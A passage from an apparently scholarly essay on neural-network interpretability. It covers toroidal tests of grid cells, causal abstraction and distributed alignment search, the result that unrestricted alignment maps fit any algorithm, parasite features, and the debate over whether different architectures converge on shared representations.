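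A failure to find a torus is harder to interpret, because the test depends on the fine timing of spikes as well as on the lattice. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, moved individual spikes by random amounts. Shifts of about 100 milliseconds made little difference, but larger ones, up to 500 milliseconds, destroyed the torus while hardly changing the grid scores.

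Sorscher and colleagues ran a similar test on one of their trained networks and also found a torus. Smoothed noise did not produce one. However, the activity of all 4,096 units together returned only approximately to its starting point after a lattice step. It returned much closer to that point when they kept only units with high grid scores.

### What path integration explains

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, argue that path integration accounts for the torus but not for the hexagons. Movements give the same result in either order and vary continuously, and firing rates are bounded. If the network's states form a group with these properties, a theorem implies that the group is a torus of some dimension. A network trained in one closed room need not meet this condition, because it can use a sheet with edges instead, as place cells do. When Xu and colleagues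 forced a model's activity onto a torus, hexagonal maps appeared only when the torus was of intermediate size. The maps were diffuse when it was small and square-like when it was large.

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an accurate and biologically feasible code for position that makes path integration easy. In their account, models that only encode position can produce hexagonal maps, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns all the lattices, so the units' maps become shifted copies of one another. Finding such shifted copies is much better evidence for the translation group than a high grid score.

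To produce several modules, a model also needs an objective that stops rewarding it for separating places whose representations are already distinct. Only two models had produced several modules without having them built in, and both used an objective that Dorrell had helped devise. One, from Schaeffer and colleagues, was trained without place-cell targets. This avoids specifying the lattice in the target, but the model combines several objectives, so its settings need to be reported just as fully.

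It remains unclear whether trained networks use their grid units to navigate. Sorscher and colleagues found that removing the units with the highest grid scores made navigation much worse, while removing those with the lowest scores had little effect. But Dorrell and Whittington describe two later studies in which the networks navigated using units with band-shaped maps and could do so without their grid units. In that case, the network tracks position along two separate directions and builds the hexagonal maps from the result, mainly because its training targets reward them.

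## Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm to any network

Removing a grid unit can show that a network needs it to navigate, but not what the unit computes. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing more specific claims. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, proposes which activations correspond to each variable, and checks whether changing those activations has the effect the algorithm predicts. The more freely the researcher can choose the correspondence, the less the test proves, and with no restrictions it proves almost nothing.

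### Swapping one variable

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of items. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, so it is yes for AABB and ABCD and no for AABC. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, each indicating whether the items in one pair match.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network for this task. A simplified version takes four inputs that are each 0 or 1, and has the hidden units

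h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Its output is |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|, where 0 means yes. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't.

An interchange intervention takes a variable's value from one input, the source, and inserts it into the computation for another input, the base. For the base 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. In the source 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair doesn't match. According to the algorithm, replacing the base's value for the first pair with the source's should change the answer to yes. In the network, this means copying h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 from the source. The output becomes |1 + 0 − 0 − 1| = 0, which means yes, as predicted.

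Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Over all pairs of inputs, copying both h₁ and h₂ gives an IIA of 100%. Copying only h₁ gives 66%, and copying nothing gives 50%, because half the sources have the same value as the base. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

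### Learning where to swap

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore looks for it along arbitrary directions, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activation patching in a transformed basis:

1. Rotate the activations of the base and the source into new coordinates.
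2. Replace the first few coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation, but not the network, so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions more often.

In the small network, rotating h₁ and h₂ by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. Swapping only the first coordinate gives an IIA of 100%, because the output depends only on the sum. But the swap can create activations that the network never produces. If the base's first pair is 0, 1 and the two values in the source's first pair are equal, the swap sets h₁ to −½, which a ReLU can't output because it is negative.

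*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced DAS and found perfect alignments for an equality relation and for entailment between words. The entailment variable turned out to be made up of representations of the individual words, so a perfect score did not establish what the network had computed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn the number of dimensions. Feucht and colleagues used a similar search to find the subspaces for calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B.

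### A map for every algorithm

Causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation, only that it can be undone. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any such map is allowed, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

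- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions. For example, transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second one, if we ignore rounding.

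The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Since different inputs produce different activations, the map can give each input its own number in every coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, and so determines every variable the algorithm computes from it.

After a swap, some coordinates identify the source and the rest identify the base. No actual input produces this combination, so the map can match it with any unused activations. The two inputs together determine what the algorithm would output after the swap, and the proof uses activations that make the network give that output. Enough of these are always available, because activations close enough to a suitable choice also work.

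The resulting map is a lookup table that stores the algorithm's output for every swap. It requires only that the network's activations be distinct and that the network be able to produce each output. The map therefore exists whether or not the network has the claimed structure, just as a matrix exists for every reordering of twelve linearly independent vectors.

### Scores on trained and untrained networks

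The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find the map. Sutter and colleagues tested this by comparing linear maps (rotations and reflections) with non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. For the hierarchical equality task, they used a three-layer network that was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, the IIA of the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are harder to find there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights.

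One algorithm, whose intermediate variable is a copy of the first item, scored about 50% with every type of map. When the researchers trained the non-linear map on 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% on those examples. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. The required map was probably too complex for the reversible network to represent.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object identification task. Given "Ann and Bob were at the bar. Bob gave a mango to", the model should answer "Ann". The algorithm's intermediate variable is whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

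In the largest model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Simpler non-linear maps reached 100% later in training. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

Each test includes a swap, so the map can steer the model to an answer it couldn't reach by itself. This is why a map can score well on a model that fails the task. Linear maps also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

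The best evidence for restricting the maps comes from networks with a known algorithm. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of items. If p, q and r stand for whether each pair matches, the answer is "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is logically the same as "q and (p or r)". They trained some networks to hold "p and q" and "q and r" in their second layer, and others to hold "q" and "p or r". They then tested both algorithms on both types of network.

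| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | The same | About 100% | Near 100% |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | q and (p or r) | About 75% | Near 100% |
| q and (p or r) | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| q and (p or r) | (p and q) or (q and r) | About 65% | About 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, but non-linear maps could not distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one. Even with linear maps, the wrong algorithm scored up to 75%, so a fairly high score is weak evidence for an algorithm unless its rivals score lower.

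### What follows for group claims

How strongly a passed intervention test supports a group structure depends on which maps the researcher allowed. For example, the claim that a layer holds the product of two rotations is substantive if the map must be linear and two-dimensional, but nearly empty if any reversible map is allowed.

The choice of swaps also matters. If we swap the total from one calendar question into another, an algorithm that adds first and then converts the total to a month predicts the same month as one that moves around a twelve-month circle, so the swap can't distinguish them with any alignment map. Feucht and colleagues could distinguish them because they moved the total into an ordinary addition problem.

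Restricting the maps to linear ones is less of a limitation for group claims than for many others. Group representations consist of matrices, so a circle of months fits in a plane, and a rotation can line up that plane with two coordinates. Sutter and colleagues cite the weekday circle and the number helix as evidence of non-linear encoding, but a linear map can isolate both if it keeps their dimensions together. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. In small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, however, a linear map can't separate a symbol from its position, because a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the position.

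### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes two kinds of input with an unrelated direction that changes the output. Their main example is the carry in two-digit addition, which is 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more.

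In a simplified example, a coordinate d is 1 if there is a carry and −1 otherwise, but the model doesn't use d to add. Another coordinate, s, is normally 0. Pushing s above 1 adds ten to the answer, and pushing it below −1 subtracts ten. A linear map can replace d and s with the new coordinates d and s − d. Replacing the base's value of the first new coordinate with the source's, then converting back, changes s by the source's d minus the base's d.

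If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none, the swap changes s from 0 to −2. The answer becomes 81, as it would in an algorithm with a carry variable. If both sums have a carry, or neither does, the swap correctly changes nothing. The intervention test succeeds even though the model never used d to compute its answer.

The researchers found such a feature in Llama-3.1-8B with a rotation followed by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix. Removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The two dimensions may therefore play a small role, though models can sometimes compensate for removed parts.

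They also moved activations across the plane spanned by the two dimensions and recorded the outputs. With a real feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, inputs of each kind already lie in the region that produces the matching output. But the carry inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the outputs changed along the other.

Restricting the maps further helps only partly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. If an invertible map and its inverse both had to meet this limit, only rotations and reflections would remain. But *Parasite Features* proves that even rotations can, under stricter conditions, produce parasite features.

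### Penalties and baselines

Researchers can report the best IIA for each level of map complexity instead of banning complex maps. This can reveal changes like the one in Pythia, where simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. But researchers have no agreed way to decide whether a small gain in IIA justifies a more complex map. The compact proofs for permutation networks avoid part of this problem by requiring that an explanation save computation.

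Researchers can also repeat the search on networks with random weights. A map class that scores 100% on them provides no evidence about the trained network. If the trained network scores higher, training has made the variable easier to reach, but the network might still not use it. The carry feature would probably pass this test, since a random network is unlikely to have a direction that adds ten to a sum.

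Control tasks test how much a map can memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced them for probes in 2019. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then trained a probe to predict it. A probe that did nearly as well on the random labels as on real grammatical categories could have succeeded by memorising words. For a claim that a network stores cosets of permutations, a similar control would divide the permutations into random blocks the same size as the cosets and repeat the search for an alignment map.

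A control can also use an algorithm that the model surely doesn't follow. *Parasite Features* tested the language model Pythia-1B for a false rule in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject takes a plural one. The slightly extended rotation produced a strong effect for this rule too.

### Which inputs to hold out

Geiger and colleagues, who helped develop causal abstraction, replied to the theorem in 2025. They compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions, physical objects implement almost any computation. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map would give complete control over the network's answers. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, since a good explanation should also predict what the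 network does with new inputs or after further training.

They also stress that Sutter and colleagues found the maps very hard to learn. This was true only for the algorithm that copies the first item. For the other algorithms, maps scored well on held-out data even when the networks were untrained, so a map's generalisation to new examples is not enough by itself to show that a network implements an algorithm.

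A map's score can depend on what is new in the test examples. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

To test a group claim, a researcher could similarly hold out some of the group's elements, for example by fitting the map using swaps among nine months and testing it on the other three. If the months lie on an evenly spaced circle, the positions of the nine determine the positions of the other three, but a lookup table would have no entries for them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might use the circle for most months but treat an ambiguous word such as "May" differently.

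## Claims that different architectures share a representation

An alignment map links a network to an algorithm, but researchers can also compare two networks directly by running both on the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are. The strongest claim based on such comparisons is that networks of all kinds are converging on one representation of the world. If they are, a ring or sphere found in one capable model should appear in other capable models.

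### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall, which correspond to images and texts in the analogy.

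Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker ones varied more. Huh and colleagues then compared image networks with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten closest images in the image network's representation and the ten captions closest to its own in the language model's representation, and counted the matches. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the image networks. But the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, where chance would give 0.01. They left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment.

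They also offered a theoretical reason for convergence. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the inner product of its vectors for observations i and j approaches log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)) plus a constant, the same quantity that produces the month circle in word embeddings. If images and texts were both complete, one-to-one records of the same events, these probabilities and the inner products would be the same for both. But real captions omit details, and text can express things a photograph can't show, such as a belief in free speech. As expected, more detailed captions raised the alignment. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared reality.

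### What the similarity measures ignore

Most of the later dispute is about two measures. Let K and L be the Gram matrices of two networks for the same n items, after subtracting each network's mean activation. Centred kernel alignment is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

where the sums run over all i and j. Nearest-neighbour overlap is

(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in networks A and B. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on this second measure, with k = 10.

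The two can disagree completely. Each network in these examples has a single activation, and the table lists its value for each item in order.

| Network A | Network B | Overlap (k = 1) | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 | 0, 1, 20, 21, 10, 11 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4, 100, 101, 103, 104 | 0, 3, 1, 4, 100, 103, 101, 104 | 0 | 0.999 |

In the first row, the items form the same pairs in both networks, but two of the pairs have swapped positions. In the second row, both networks separate the same two clusters but arrange the items within them differently.

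Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain in an appendix to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that each measure ignores certain changes to a network.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch after the best rotation) | Rotations and reflections |
| CKA | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
| Canonical correlation analysis | Any invertible linear map |
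| Representational similarity analysis with rank correlation | Any change that keeps the order of the dissimilarities between pairs |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps each item's k nearest neighbours |

These differences matter for claims about symmetry. If CKA is 1, the two Gram matrices are equal up to scale, so any permutation of the items that leaves one unchanged also leaves the other unchanged. Neighbour overlap does not guarantee this. Suppose one network places the weekdays on an evenly spaced ring and another places them on an open arc. With k = 2, only Monday and Sunday have different neighbours in the two networks, and each has one neighbour in common. The overlap is 0.86, against 0.33 by chance, although only the ring has the cyclic symmetry.

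### Why scores rise when nothing is shared

Gröger and colleagues showed that wide networks get high CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. In a space with many more dimensions than there are items, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. Both networks' Gram matrices are then close to the identity matrix, which makes them similar to each other.

The size of the effect follows from averaging over a group, in this case all n! ways of pairing the images with the captions. Averaging L over all pairings makes its diagonal entries equal and its off-diagonal entries equal. The expected CKA for random pairings is therefore

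√(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1),

a classical formula that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use in *From Plato to Aristotle*. PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions. For independent Gaussian activations of width d, the formula gives about d/(n + d). With 1,024 images, that is 0.5 for networks of width 1,024 and 0.8 for networks of width 4,096. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still tends to grow with width. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1), whatever the width.

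Width also inflates CKA when two networks do share part of their signal. In an example from Gröger and colleagues, with unlimited data CKA would settle at a value below 1 that depends on the size of the shared part, but with a fixed number of items it approaches 1 as the networks get wider.

The second source of inflation is the search over layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best pair. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 576 would be about three standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of four would be about one. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper networks still have more pairs that could score high by chance.

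### Calibration by permutation

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues used a label-shuffle null that repeats the search over layers:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle which caption belongs to which image, using the same shuffle in every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2 a few hundred times.
4. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and take the 95th percentile as the threshold.
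5. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. If the result is negative, set it to zero.

Calibration leaves a perfect score at 1. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the large model now looks less aligned.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs, each made up of an image network and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. The table gives the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability.

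| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on global geometry. It was proposed as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, who had found only a weak trend in CKA. The trend in their main measure remained in the later analysis.

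All 204 pairs still scored significantly higher than the shuffles on both types of measure, so image networks and language models do share some global structure. The evidence that they share more of it as the language models improve is weaker, although about half of the correlation remained for ordinary CKA. The 204 pairs contain only twelve language models from three families, so they are far from independent.

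Gröger and colleagues also concluded that local distances differ between the networks, because a version of CKA restricted to very close pairs fell to chance. But there may have been almost no pairs close enough to compare. This version weights two items at distance r by exp(−r²/2σ²), with σ = 0.1. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that an image and its nearest neighbour in the same Wikipedia set have an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in one image network. For vectors of length 1, that is a distance of 0.63, which gives a weight of two billionths.

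### Two replies

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had mixed up the effect of scale with the effect of using exact distances. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two effects, the paper added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and then counts the links that two networks' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also increased with model capability.

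They then gave shared links less weight when the links' lengths differed between the two networks. The trend flattened as this penalty grew stricter, for both neighbours and trees. But at the setting they call moderate, a link whose lengths differ by 5% loses more than 99% of its weight. It would help to know how two copies of one model, trained from different seeds, score at that setting.

Shi and colleagues pointed out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, and they accounted for about 88% of the links shared by image networks and language models in the study's data. Comparing trees is therefore mostly another way to measure local overlap. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but the matches showed no clear trend with model size.

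Their main objection to the calibration concerns the maximum over layers. In the shuffled data, the highest CKA tends to come from the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that match best in the real data. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the real score does, calibration can reverse a trend. They measured the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models:

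| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

That seems right, partly because the trends are fragile. When Shi and colleagues changed how they normalised the activations, the mid-depth trends for BLOOMZ went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each, and three models can be ranked in six ways, so no trend within either family can have a p-value below 1/6. Gröger and colleagues also found that the trend in CKA with an unbiased estimator vanished after calibration, while Shi and colleagues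 found that it hardly changed, perhaps because one group measured trends across families and the other within them.

Gröger and colleagues had suggested that different networks keep the same order of distances and differ only in scale. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting one network's distances to another's, first with a straight line and then with any increasing function. The increasing function explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than the line did, so the networks also differ in how they order distances.

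### How local the shared neighbourhoods are

With 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the set, and they may not be very similar to it. Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours, k, at 10 but searched much larger collections. The overlap between an image network's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable only when k grew in proportion to the collection. For a photograph of a car, the image network's closest match might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's closest caption might name the same model of car. They conclude that the two networks share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that the improvement with language ability levels off in recent models.

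Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection makes the test finer, and they measured how quickly the overlap falls for different kinds of pairs. For every tenfold increase in the number of images, their fitted slopes imply these typical changes:

| Networks compared | Fall in overlap |
|---|---|
| Pythia models from different seeds | 2% |
| Two different image networks | 38% |
| An image network and a language model | 73% |
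| Chance | 90% |

The first row is the most useful baseline because it shows that two networks' representations can match in fine detail. Representations in image networks and language models still match much less closely.

### A symmetry that changes the similarity score

Calibration deals with scores that are too high, but scores can also be too low. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks that differ only by a symmetry of their inputs can have different Gram matrices, which neuroscientists call representational similarity matrices.

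In their example, the inputs are directions on a ring. Four neurons have preferred directions φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. Each neuron responds with the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or with zero if the cosine is negative. The direction can be decoded equally well for any offset φ. Subtracting the response of the φ + 180° neuron from that of the φ neuron gives the cosine of the input's angle relative to φ, and subtracting the response of the φ + 270° neuron from that of the φ + 90° neuron gives the sine.

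Now take the inputs 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. For φ between 0° and 90°, their Gram matrix is

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | s | 0 | s |
| 90° | s | 1 | s | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | s | 1 | s |
| 270° | s | 0 | s | 1 |

with s = sin φ cos φ. If φ is 0°, each input activates a different neuron and s is 0. If φ is 45°, each input activates two neurons, adjacent inputs have one of these in common, and s is ½. The CKA between these two equivalent networks is 0.82, or about 0.94 if the inputs cover the whole ring.

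Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved that the Gram matrix stays the same for all inputs only if the network is equivariant with a length-preserving ρ(g). Most networks don't meet this condition. They found the same problem in networks trained on images. Noise in training can also make the offset drift, so a network's representation may appear to change while its function stays the same.

The size of the effect depends on the code. With eight of these neurons instead of four, the CKA for the same four inputs never falls below 0.99. The problem should be worst in sparse codes, where few neurons respond to each input. It also applies only when the task respects the symmetry, because the offset matters if a network has to treat upright objects differently from sideways ones.

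### Four levels at which networks can agree

Two networks can match in their output, their spectrum (which frequencies or irreps carry most of the activations' strength), their readable geometry (which properties a simple probe can read from the arrangement of the items), or their algorithm. A match in one of these doesn't guarantee a match in another.

| Same | Different | Example |
|---|---|---|
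| Output | Spectrum | Permutation networks from different seeds learn different irreps |
| Output | Geometry | Networks navigate accurately with or without grid cells |
| Spectrum | Readable geometry | A transformer and an LSTM both have a peak at period 10, but a linear probe can read the last digit only from the transformer |
| Readable geometry | Algorithm | Clock and Pizza networks start from the same circles |
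| Algorithm | Spectrum | Modular addition networks from different seeds use one algorithm with different frequencies |

The last row means that the levels can't be ranked in a single order with the algorithm at the top. For the third row, Fu and colleagues grouped numbers by last digit and measured the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, along the direction where this ratio is highest. The ratio was about a hundred times lower in the LSTM.

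Even in a linear network, the output does not determine the geometry of the representation. If the last layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, replacing h by Vh and W by WV⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible V. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders from different starting points to see whether this matters in practice. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within the tolerance set in advance, at any finite sample size tested. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 training examples.

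At the geometric level, networks that meet a stronger criterion for agreement also meet the weaker ones. If they agree on all distances between items, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on each item's nearest neighbours. The Platonic hypothesis is about agreement on distances, but most of its evidence concerns nearest neighbours, which is one of the weakest criteria.

### What a universality claim should report

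A claim that different networks share a structure should first specify the level at which they share it. "Both models represent numbers with Fourier features" could mean that both models' representations have peaks in their Fourier spectra, that remainders can be decoded from both, or that both add numbers by the same method. Each of these needs its own test. High CKA or neighbour overlap is evidence only about geometry.

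The null hypothesis also has to match the claim. Shuffled pairings test whether two networks have anything in common. To claim that networks converge, researchers need to choose the layers and preprocessing in advance, then show that similarity grows with capability. To support a claim of shared group structure, they could fit the map from each month to the next in each network, align the two networks using some of the months, and test whether the maps still correspond for the remaining months.

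The number of seeds and architectures tested limits how general the claim can be. If all four seeds tested show a structure, the true share of networks that have it could still be as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level. If ten out of ten do, it could be as low as 74%. Different sizes of one model family share most of their design and training data, so they don't count as separate architectures. As with grid cells, the report should also include the networks that don't show the structure.

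Finally, researchers should check whether the match comes from the data or the tokenizer. For example, the Fourier peaks for numbers appear even in plain counts of the training text, so finding them in ten architectures adds little. Researchers can separate these explanations by training on altered text or by splitting numbers into tokens differently. The choice of test inputs may also affect the match. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) stresses that activations depend on the inputs as well as on the model. For images and captions, a simple baseline would replace the language model with counts of the words in each caption. If those counts shared nearly as many neighbours with the image network as the language model did, most of the alignment would come from the captions themselves.
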